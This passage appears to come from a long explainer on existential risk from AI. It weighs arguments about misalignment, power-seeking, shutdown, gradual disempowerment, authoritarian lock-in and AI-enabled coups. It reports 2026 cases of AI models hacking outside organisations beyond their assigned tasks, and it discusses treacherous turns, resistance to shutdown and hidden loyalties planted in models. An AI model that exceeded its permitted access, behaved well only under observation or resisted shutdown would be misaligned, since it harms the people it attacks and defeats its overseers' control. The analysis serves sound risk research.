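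Thorstad accepts all of this but denies that it shows extreme misalignment. The examples come mostly from very simple systems, while language models have learned a great deal about what people value. In a well-known story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects systems to learn the wrong goals less often as they learn from a wider range of situations.

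The model's answer shows that it can recognise the mistake, but it is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act after long training that rewards results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason for caution, which is that an objective rewarding outcomes leaves the choice of means open. A sufficiently capable system can then find extreme means that nobody thought to rule out. In that case the danger comes from the system's extraordinary competence, so good behaviour by weaker systems offers only limited reassurance.

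The number of systems matters too. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that even if the first sufficiently capable system is safe, every later one must also avoid catastrophic misalignment, or earlier systems must stop it.

#### Will misaligned systems seek power?

The usual reason for expecting power-seeking is "instrumental convergence", the idea that the same intermediate goals are useful for many final goals. A system can achieve little after people switch it off and can usually achieve more with money and computers, whether its goal is to cure diseases or make paperclips.

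Thorstad objects that the argument for AI takeover moves too quickly from what is useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people would try to rule the world. The argument requires that AI systems would pursue power even if it meant disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

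Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that AI agents would normally seek power. In the best-known model, by Turner and colleagues, an agent does best under most possible reward functions by keeping its options open, and being shut down removes nearly all of those options. Thorstad argues that such theorems don't show that AI agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replies that critics have shown that instrumental convergence lacks support, not that it is false. It concedes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general proof or even formal statement of the claim. The fourth premise is therefore neither proven nor refuted, and is probably the one informed people can most reasonably disagree about.

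#### Could people stop them?

A company could presumably switch off a system that had started to misbehave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that arguments from instrumental convergence need substantial extra assumptions to show that shutdown would be catastrophically difficult, and that arguments from observed behaviour need much more evidence. A system might resist shutdown but be unable to prevent it, and early failures would give people a chance to improve their defences.

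Carlsmith replies that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable misaligned system would work against the people trying to contain it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an off switch may not be enough if a system runs in many places, people depend on it, or nobody detects the problem in time. For example, a hospital can't easily disconnect the software that runs its equipment, even when staff have begun to distrust it.

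#### Would it be a catastrophe?

Some philosophers deny the last premise, either because they hold the person-affecting view described earlier or because they think wiser and more numerous successors could replace humanity without loss. Carlsmith doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. He is concerned with AI systems taking power from people who have lost control of them, not with people choosing to hand it over after careful thought. This distinction is a reply to people who welcome the idea of successors, but not to those who would welcome whatever successors happened to take over.

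### AI systems that broke into other organisations in 2026

The debate used to rely on toy experiments and imaginary superintelligences. In 2026, companies began to disclose cases in which their own models had attacked outside systems. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes several:

- In July, OpenAI revealed that a combination of its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable model still in internal testing. OpenAI called it a "significant security incident".
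- Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. They were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.
- In early August, Meta reported a similar case, in which a model found ways around another company's digital security.

These incidents support parts of the argument and show that unauthorised action by AI systems is no longer purely hypothetical. The models had enough skill to break into real organisations, and they went beyond the tasks people had given them.

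The incidents don't show that any of the models were seeking lasting power. A system working on a security exercise might attack an outside server because the answer seems to be there, and stop once it has the answer. Observers also noted that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so the incidents aren't a fair measure of how the models behave in ordinary use. The companies also found out what had happened, although they could disclose only the cases they had noticed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway.

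The better an AI system is at recognising tests, the weaker its good behaviour in them is as evidence that it is aligned. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists some systems' knowledge of whether they are in training or in real use as a precondition for catastrophe. A system that can tell the difference might behave well only while people are checking. Grey and Segerie call it a "treacherous turn" when a system appears aligned in training and then reveals other priorities once it is capable enough and in use. A model can also mistake a real server for part of an exercise and attack it without meaning any harm outside the exercise.

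In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. His warning is about the agents' capabilities, and whether they would try to do this depends on the third and fourth premises.

### Five meanings of "unaligned AI"

Researchers don't always use the domain's name for takeover alone. Ord's 2020 book estimates the existential risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence", at about 1 in 10 over the next century, without saying exactly what the term covers. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds five possible meanings. An imaginary AI system that helps a government with its defence could go wrong in all five ways:

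- The system isn't trying to do what its operators want. It gains control of the country's weapons because that helps it reach a goal of its own.
- It tries to help but makes a catastrophic mistake, such as reporting a missile attack that isn't happening.
- It does exactly what its operator wants, and the operator is a general who wants to conquer the world.
- It faithfully serves values that people believe they hold but would reject after more thought. For example, it might enforce permanent surveillance because frightened citizens asked for safety at any price.
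- It works as intended but has dangerous side effects. It becomes so good at finding enemy submarines that a rival, afraid of losing its weapons, prepares to fire them at the first alarm.

Only the first case clearly fits the definition of misaligned AI as a system with goals that nobody intended. In the second, the system has the right goals but wrong judgement. The general's system follows orders, and the submarine tracker works well. The fourth case depends on whether "intended" means what people ask for or what they would want on reflection.

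Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, which he finds the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions builders who care more about winning wars or making profits than about human values, a slow slide into a future run by AI, and deliberate misuse. Aird can't tell whether Ord's estimate for "unaligned AI" includes these other dangers, omits them because they are negligible, or omits them even though they are serious. In the last case, the total risk from AI is higher than his estimate. Aird tentatively thinks that each of the first four meanings could contribute substantially to the risk, and that none matters more than the other three together.

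### Sorting AI risks by cause

Researchers often avoid this ambiguity by asking who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. Grey and Segerie distinguish misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm; misalignment, in which the AI system pursues the wrong goals; and systemic risk, in which harm emerges from the way many people and AI systems interact. Other researchers use "accident" for a category that includes both misalignment and honest mistakes, and "structural" instead of "systemic".

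The general's system is then a case of misuse, and the submarine tracker creates a structural risk. The false report of an attack is an accident, but it has no obvious place in Grey and Segerie's version, because they treat accidents as a factor that worsens every kind of risk. They treat competition between developers, corporate indifference and failures to cooperate the same way. Sienicki and Sienicki instead give organisational failure and competition their own categories alongside misalignment and misuse.

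Separating misalignment from misuse helps in choosing a remedy. Restricting access to a model can reduce misuse but doesn't change the model's goals. Better training might correct those goals, but it could also make the model more useful to someone who wants to misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats this as a dilemma and argues that the risk of catastrophe remains unacceptably high whether or not developers succeed in aligning the most capable systems.

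Many cases have more than one cause. According to Grey and Segerie, Slattery and colleagues analyzed over 1,600 documented AI risks and found that many did not fit neatly into any single category. Somebody might corrupt a model's training on purpose, so that misuse produces misalignment. A company might also skip safety tests because a rival is about to release a similar product. If the untested system then escapes control and causes harm, the harm comes from its goals, but the system was in use because of competition.

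Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* sorts AI risks by the part AI plays in a catastrophe. In one branch, misaligned AI that seeks power causes the catastrophe directly. In a second, AI makes other existential risks worse, for example by helping people design pathogens or by exposing hidden nuclear launch sites to attack. In a third, it worsens risk factors such as conflict and damage to shared knowledge. A smaller branch covers the extreme suffering that might result if powerful AI systems threatened one another.

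The second branch also includes three kinds of AI-enabled dystopia. A small group might use AI to rule everyone else. Competition might shape the future so strongly that people become powerless without ever explicitly losing control to AI systems. Clarke calls this value erosion. Or people might use AI to make a mediocre set of values or institutions permanent. Clarke connects these with Ord's distinctions between dystopias that a few people enforce, that nobody wants, and that people want.

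Clarke's first branch is much narrower than the loosest reading of "unaligned AI" because it excludes misaligned systems that don't seek power. One reader of the classification welcomed this exclusion, saying that people often mistake worries about AI for worries about such systems. But AI systems with slightly wrong goals could do great damage if society let them make most of its decisions.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

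In a takeover, the catastrophe usually happens at a recognisable moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which favours the decisive view.

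Kasirzadeh illustrates the alternative with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to create deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem weakens the defences against the others. For example, people who distrust their government may ignore its warnings about a new disease, and a government short of tax revenue can't repair the grid.

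Some of the damage in this story comes from criminals and governments misusing AI systems, and the rest is structural. None of it requires an AI system to secretly plan to seize power. The story also spans the biological, cyber and epistemic domains.

The two views differ partly in emphasis. A takeover may follow years of growing dependence on AI, and an accumulative collapse still needs a trigger, so they disagree about whether the gradual build-up or the final event is the main cause. If the final shock was modest and would have done little harm to a healthier society, looking for one dangerous system would have missed the main problem.

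### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without a takeover or a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment and argued for its importance in a 2025 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, fight, buy things and cooperate, a need that AI could remove.

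In the economy, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and then managers because it decides faster. Most people lose their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. In culture, AI systems make most of what people read and watch. Ideologies that left their followers unable to work or raise children have tended to die out, but this check weakens once society no longer depends on human labour. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits instead of its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them.

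These changes can reinforce one another. People without economic power have less influence over politicians, who then do less to protect those people's incomes. In a culture that admires efficiency, people may see human decisions as a waste of time. Each step might benefit the people who take it, and elections might continue throughout. But eventually people would be unable to reverse the changes and might even lose the resources they need to survive.

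*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment and a takeover by a single system as independent routes to the same result, in which people keep formal authority that no longer has any force. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Bales's three kinds of disempowerment, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the main role in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could bring about the second and third without anything that looks like conquest.

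#### Does it depend on misalignment?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. If AI does all the work, the income goes to its human owners, and governments could tax it and give the money to people. A few dozen leaders of states and companies would still have formal power, and honest AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. On this view, extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment is perhaps ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

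The critique adds that a slow process gives people time to respond. It also argues that AI is unlikely to remain slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were aligned well enough to help, they would soon fix the remaining problems. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

*Also very rough response*, which defends the original idea, replies that much depends on what "aligned" means. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves of. It does if "aligned" means something as demanding as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

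They also doubt that formal power would remain real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another participant objects that the British kings' loss of power looks more like a takeover followed by surrender than a gradual, peaceful change. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this.

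The defenders' economic argument is stronger. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but a person who lives entirely on investments or state payments may have no other income if those stop. Ownership would protect people only as long as the state enforced their rights. The defenders also point out that AI systems working for a government might serve the institution, while its nominal leaders approve whatever it produces. If the systems served the president personally, the result could instead be a dictatorship.

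The critic asks why those leaders wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. The defenders answer that leaders could have reasons not to. Rivals may fail to agree on how to share the benefits of slowing down, or a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI takes over. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight routes to permanent disempowerment that remain even after researchers have worked out how to build systems that people can shut down. In some of them, people have superhuman advisers that aren't plotting against them.

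#### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out conflict. In their accounts, feedback loops make things steadily worse, while the people who lose their jobs and influence do little about it. People have often opposed new technologies, refused them or changed how others used them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

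Given this criticism, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future could still be dangerous. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause great upheaval before such AI arrives. Unrest might stop companies from replacing workers, or it might persuade a frightened government to rely on AI for policing. Resistance is also easier while strikes still hurt employers, so people would need to act before losing most of their economic power.

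There is little direct evidence of gradual disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in real use of chatbots, such as conversations that distort someone's view of reality or lead them to value judgements that aren't really their own. It notes that relying on a chatbot's advice isn't necessarily harmful, and describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything that happens in a conversation. It predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone.

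One test of whether a case of gradual disempowerment belongs under misaligned AI is whether giving every system the goals its users intended would prevent it. If the systems flatter their users and hide bad news against their users' wishes, better alignment would help, so the case belongs. If each system serves its own company or ministry as intended, and people lose influence because those institutions no longer need them, the cause is structural. Preventing it would require changes to taxes, ownership and political rights, which an AI developer cannot make by training a better model.

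## How does authoritarian lock-in differ from concentration of power through AI?

People can also lose power to other people, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. The list of eight covers this danger twice, as concentration of power through AI, which is a process, and as authoritarian lock-in, which is a result that persists.

Authoritarian lock-in and concentration of power can each occur without the other. For example, the Khmer Rouge's power was extremely concentrated but did not last. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recounts that the regime murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population but ruled for just four years before a foreign army defeated it.

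Lock-in could happen without concentration of power if large majorities in every country approved a world constitution that was enforced by AI systems and included no way to amend it. No small group would have seized power, but people born a thousand years later would live under rules they couldn't change. Bostrom considered a less planned case, in which society settles into an arrangement that permanently prevents progress, although no world government imposes it. He noted that economic and technological progress has stalled or reversed for long periods in many places.

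| | Temporary | Locked in |
|---|---|---|
| A few people hold power | the Khmer Rouge | a dictator whose AI systems enforce his wishes after his death |
| Many people share power | an ordinary democracy | a popular constitution that nobody can ever amend |

The popular constitution would be lock-in, but it would be *authoritarian* lock-in only if it were oppressive, for example if it let a majority permanently deny rights to a minority. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours adds another possible case, a state that refuses to protect AI systems even if they deserve moral consideration.

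Grey and Segerie also list power concentration and value lock-in separately. They class AI surveillance that controls hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential one. Less convincingly, they put both power concentration and value lock-in under systemic risk, which they define as harm that no single actor intended. That definition fits a market in which a few companies slowly outgrow the rest, but a coup is deliberate, so it fits better under misuse.

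### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the chances of permanent tyranny in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. In extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao Zedong died.

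Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. If totalitarianism always collapses on its own, it probably doesn't belong among the global catastrophic risks. But if those regimes failed by accident, future dictators could learn from their failures, and preventing such a regime from starting would be extremely important.

Past regimes fell to some combination of foreign enemies, resistance at home and succession problems. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy and imperial Japan. Succession can weaken a regime because a new leader may be less committed to it than the old one. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

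Caplan argues that foreign rivals make succession harder for a regime. To survive, the regime needs future leaders who believe in it, and the easiest way to produce them is to shield them from foreign ideas. But a country that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its potential leaders see how people live there, which may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technology is anything that helps solve succession, and that the most dangerous political change is movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals.

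Some rulers have tried to avoid needing a successor by living longer. Several Chinese emperors experimented with elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained poisons such as lead. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Bostrom describes a more effective method that is not yet possible. Someone would copy a human mind onto a computer, where it could run faster, improve itself and prevent anyone else from doing the same. One person would then have seized power and would not need a successor.

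To control humanity's whole future, a regime must also dominate the world, and no totalitarian state has come close. The British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people. Communist governments ruled about a third of the world's population in the mid-1980s, but they were often hostile to one another. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime entrenched in a single great power. By Caplan's reasoning, though, such a regime would still be vulnerable to the example of its neighbours.

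### How AI could make a regime last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could remove each of these obstacles. They think it would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values and to run institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has four main steps:

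1. *Recording the values.* People pass on a tradition imperfectly, but computers can copy a digital record exactly. Error-correcting codes store extra information, from which a computer can detect and repair damage.
2. *Interpreting them.* A written rule becomes ambiguous when circumstances change. The institution could therefore also keep AI systems that understand what its founders wanted, and consult them about new cases. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.
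3. *Carrying them out.* AI systems would govern, police and fight, so the institution would not depend on people who might change their minds. It could regularly compare these systems with stored originals and replace any that had drifted.
4. *Defending the institution.* With overwhelming military and economic power, it could stop rivals from arming and rebels from organising. Copies of its records and systems in many places would protect it from natural disasters.

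A dictator who achieved all this would have no succession problem, because the AI systems could keep following the same instructions after the dictator's death. Surveillance would let the regime suppress resistance at home, and military superiority would protect it from foreign enemies if it could get far enough ahead of them.

*AGI and Lock-in* shows what might be possible, not what is likely. Its scenario starts with an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up, or that already dominates them. The method would work equally well for good and bad values. A constitution that guaranteed free speech could last as long as one that banned it, but any mistakes in that constitution could last just as long.

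#### Could people trust the AI systems?

The argument assumes that the founders can build AI systems that reliably have the intended goals. A dictator who relied on badly designed systems might lose power to them. The outcome could still be a form of lock-in, but it would belong in the misaligned AI category.

A goal would be easiest to preserve if an AI system stored its values separately from the rest of its thinking and could consult but not edit them. The system could then learn indefinitely without changing its values. In today's language models, knowledge and values come from the same training and are mixed together. If this remains true of more advanced systems, learning could gradually change their values. The institution could prevent that by replacing its systems with the stored originals, but the originals' knowledge of the world they had to govern would become increasingly outdated.

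A narrower objection is that error correction with any fixed number of backup copies will eventually fail. This limit rules out a guarantee that lasts forever, but it offers little protection against a regime that wants to last ten thousand years, because adding copies delays the failure and takes few resources.

#### Can any regime foresee enough?

A regime that lasted for thousands of years would encounter inventions and ideas that its founders never imagined. A medieval king who wanted to preserve his society might have planned for heresy and rebellion, but he would hardly have thought of the printing press. Detailed rules would soon be out of date, while general rules would leave a lot to interpretation, which could change the regime's values.

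Finnveden and colleagues' second step is a partial answer. The regime would not have to predict the printing press if capable advisers could recognise the danger when somebody built one. It could also ban any research that might surprise it. A regime with serious competitors could not sustain such a ban, because they would overtake it. Caplan's point about rivals therefore also applies to regimes that use AI.

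Even good advisers could not report the founders' wishes on questions about which the founders had none. Suppose a dictator ordered that his nation should rule forever, and centuries later there were digital copies of its citizens. Two sets of AI systems, both faithful to the order, could disagree about whether the copies belonged to the nation. If each controlled part of the army, the disagreement could end in civil war. Storing more copies of the order would not help, because both sides would already agree on its wording.

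Technology could also help the regime's opponents, for example by making it easier to share information. Cultural and economic pressures might change what people and institutions value even if all AI systems worked as intended. These objections make a regime lasting millions of years look doubtful, but they are weaker against one lasting centuries, which would still outlast everyone alive when it began.

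### How a few people could seize power with AI

Somebody has to establish a regime before it can last. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

People who seize power have always needed help. A president who ignores an election needs officials to carry out illegal orders, and a general who stages a coup needs soldiers to follow. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could make such refusals less important.

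#### Loyal replacements

If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, a leader can use them to replace people who might refuse an order, and the systems won't refuse. The replacement could begin lawfully. A government might buy drones because they are cheaper than soldiers, and software because it processes tax returns faster. People might not notice how much power had moved to the leader until the leader gave an illegal order and the systems carried it out.

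Whether this happens depends on whose instructions the systems follow. They could be designed to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to, or to require approval from several officials. A leader who planned to abuse them would prefer systems that followed only one person's orders.

#### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve its users while secretly serving someone else. A chief executive or a few engineers might train a model to behave normally until the armed forces and government had installed it widely, and then to help the conspirators take control. Foreign spies who gained access to the training process might do the same.

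A human conspiracy that had to recruit thousands of people would probably leak. With AI, a single hidden loyalty in a widely used model would be present in every copy. If companies used such a model to help train later ones, the loyalty might carry over without further action by the conspirators. Testers could easily miss it, since they would have to guess which circumstances would make the model act on it.

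#### Exclusive access

A group with much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems, influence public opinion or design weapons. A company with enough computers can run huge numbers of copies of its best model at once, while a talented human adviser has limited time. If the company also uses AI to improve its AI, a lead of a few months might grow before competitors or the government understood what the company could do.

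In the extreme case, described by Bostrom, a small group controls the first superintelligence. The future might then reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers", and concentration of power and lock-in would happen at almost the same time.

#### Obstacles to such a coup

Armies still need people to drive trucks, repair aircraft and guard bases, so a leader can't yet replace everyone who might refuse orders. Several companies also have similar AI systems. Exclusive access to a better system is more dangerous when the lead is larger, because a group with a small lead would face opponents with capable AI advisers of their own.

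The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems more than almost anyone else does. During a coup, they couldn't easily ask other people to check the systems' work, because those people might expose them. If the systems had hidden goals, the plotters would be giving them an army. Some attempts at human takeover could therefore end in AI takeover, so making coups less likely also reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

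### Stronger private models and the Pentagon dispute

The gap in access already exists. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved unreleased models. In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Many of the employees were worried about safety because the models had been hard to control in tests.

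Withholding a dangerous model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but increases the risk of a coup by giving people inside the company an ability that nobody else has. The Axios report and the disclosures show that the public can't judge the most advanced AI from the models companies sell. They don't suggest that anyone at these companies is planning to seize power. Anthropic itself responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

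A legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense concerns who decides what a government's AI will do. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

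The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

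Both sides' arguments resemble concerns in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would be among a government's most useful tools for controlling its own population, so limits on them make loyal replacements less dangerous. But a company that can change how military software behaves has power that no voter gave it, and it would be an obvious place to insert a hidden loyalty. The public has to trust the company if it sets the limits, or the government if it accepts none. Laws about which orders military AI must refuse, with inspectors who answer to neither side, could reduce the need to trust either.

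### Multiplying seizure by persistence

The chance that a small group seizes power and keeps it is

P(lock-in through seizure) = P(seizure) × P(persistence | seizure)

The last term is the probability that the regime lasts, given that somebody has established it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small group has a 4% chance of seizing decisive power over the world this century, and that its regime would then have a 1% chance of falling each year. The chance that the regime lasts a thousand years is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004, so the probability of a seizure followed by a thousand-year regime is less than 1 in 500,000.

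If AI reduced the yearly chance of falling from 1% to 0.1%, the regime would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.999<sup>1000</sup>), and the overall probability would rise to about 1.5%. This tenfold cut in yearly risk would make a thousand-year reign more than 8,000 times as likely. Real regimes don't face the same danger every year, and the death of a leader is especially risky. But the calculation shows why the short lives of past regimes are reassuring only if AI does not greatly change the yearly odds.

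The second probability must be conditional on seizure, because the same technology could help a group both to take power and to keep it. Imagine that there is an even chance of either of two worlds:

| | Chance of seizure | Chance of persistence given seizure | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems reliably obey one person | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| AI systems do not | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |

The average chance of seizure is 5%, and the simple average of the two chances of persistence is 26%. Multiplying these averages gives 1.3%, which is too low because most seizures happen in the world where a regime would also be more likely to last. The correct answer is the average of the last column, about 2%.

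Published estimates of the probability of stable totalitarianism vary, and they don't all measure the same thing. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, acknowledging that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours used what it calls a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. It reasons that a regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and entrench itself, and it expects resistance at each stage.

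The formula leaves out lock-in that begins without a seizure of power, such as the popular constitution or the gradual disempowerment described earlier, so an estimate of all lock-in would need to add those cases. The formula also leaves out the harm from a seizure that doesn't last. The twentieth century's totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, perhaps more than 100 million, though none became permanent.

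### When protection from one danger increases another

Governments might try to prevent catastrophes by watching everyone who could cause one. An international agency could monitor the computers that train advanced AI, inspect laboratories and punish violations. The same powers would be extremely useful to a tyrant who took over the agency.

Caplan considers this a serious danger. He imagines that people could use exaggerated fears of doom to justify a world government that then becomes totalitarian, and suggests that "unification itself is the greater threat". He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Many countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century became rich through gradual growth, while some that waged "total war" on it starved.

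One weakness of the comparison with poverty is that a country can correct a slow response to poverty later, but nobody can correct a policy after human extinction. Doing nothing is cautious only if the original threat is small or recoverable. Caplan also says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming or asteroids will end in tyranny.

Others have made similar arguments about world government in general. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2017) calls global governance a "problematic solution" to existential threats. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people can sometimes "vote with their feet" by leaving a country whose government they dislike, but nobody could leave a world government. It supports globalisation and argues that the world can solve its problems without a global state. 80,000 Hours shares the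 worry about a takeover but thinks that managing catastrophic risks might require international institutions with strong enforcement powers. It says it doesn't know how to balance these two concerns.

The choice is especially difficult with AI. If governments combined all advanced AI development into a single project, developers would have less reason to skip safety tests to beat a rival. But whoever controlled the project would have exclusive access to the strongest systems. If companies instead released every model to everyone, no group would have that advantage, but anyone planning a biological attack could use the models.

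How much one danger increases the other depends on the powers a safeguard creates. A telescope that searches for asteroids gives nobody control over other people. An inspector who can report a dangerous AI project has some power, and an agency that can also read private messages, arrest people and run the only advanced AI systems has far more. Separating these functions would make a takeover harder, though it could slow the response to an emergency.

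Some measures help against both dangers. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to assist a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems so that no leader has them alone. A check that finds a loyalty planted by an engineer might also find a goal that nobody intended. Access could be shared without being public. A court, a legislature and an independent inspectorate could each use a strong model to examine how the government was using its own, without giving access to someone who wanted to build a virus.

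## Which domain does a mixed case belong to, and what does overlap do to the estimates?

Many plausible catastrophes cross the boundaries between domains. Four imaginary cases show how:

- A terrorist uses an AI model to make a pathogen and releases it.
- A misaligned AI system makes and releases a pathogen because people stand in the way of its goal.
- AI agents break into a country's missile-warning network. Officers mistake the false signals for an attack and launch nuclear weapons.
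- Engineers secretly train a widely used AI system to be loyal to a political leader, who then uses it to seize power.

Putting each case in a single domain requires a rule. The rule could sort cases by who or what started the harm, by the means that did the damage, by the point at which somebody could best have intervened, or by the outcome.

| Case | By initiator | By means | By best point of intervention | By outcome |
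|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist's pathogen | misuse of AI by a person, which has no domain on the list of eight | biological | biological or AI: screen orders for DNA, or stop the model from helping | global catastrophe |
| Misaligned system's pathogen | misaligned AI | biological | misaligned AI: find the bad goal before the system can act on it | extinction |
| False alarm | cyber, or misaligned AI if nobody ordered the break-in | nuclear | nuclear: give officers more time to check an alarm | global catastrophe, perhaps unrecoverable collapse |
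| Secretly loyal system | concentration of power through AI | AI systems in the army and civil service, which have no domain either | concentration of power: test for hidden loyalties before anyone installs the system | authoritarian lock-in |

No case falls in the same domain in every column. The two pathogens could even be the same virus, and classifying them by initiator would still put them in different domains, although classifying them by means would put them in the same one.

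### Who would be responsible?

A criminal court would start with the initiator. It could convict the terrorist, the people who ordered the break-in, and the leader and engineers who planted the hidden loyalty. A court can't imprison a misaligned AI system, so responsibility would pass to the people who built or used it, and they might argue that the system had acted on its own.

According to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a lawsuit by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A court would still have to decide which of these people should pay. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so in the worst cases such a law helps only if it makes companies more careful beforehand.

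Under the rule about means, responsibility is mostly a duty to respond. Health ministries would have to treat the sick and look for a vaccine whether a terrorist or a machine had made the virus. In the false alarm, responsibility also includes blame, because officers fired the missiles and their government had chosen a policy that gave them only minutes to decide.

The people best placed to prevent a catastrophe may have had no part in causing it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the people who create a risk often have the most leverage over it, but that almost anyone could in principle act. For example, hackers may live in a country that protects them, while the government they attacked can redesign its warning system. The intervention rule would therefore make a defence ministry responsible for preventing the false alarm, AI developers responsible for preventing the misaligned system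 and the hidden loyalty, and DNA suppliers and AI companies jointly responsible for preventing the terrorist's pathogen.

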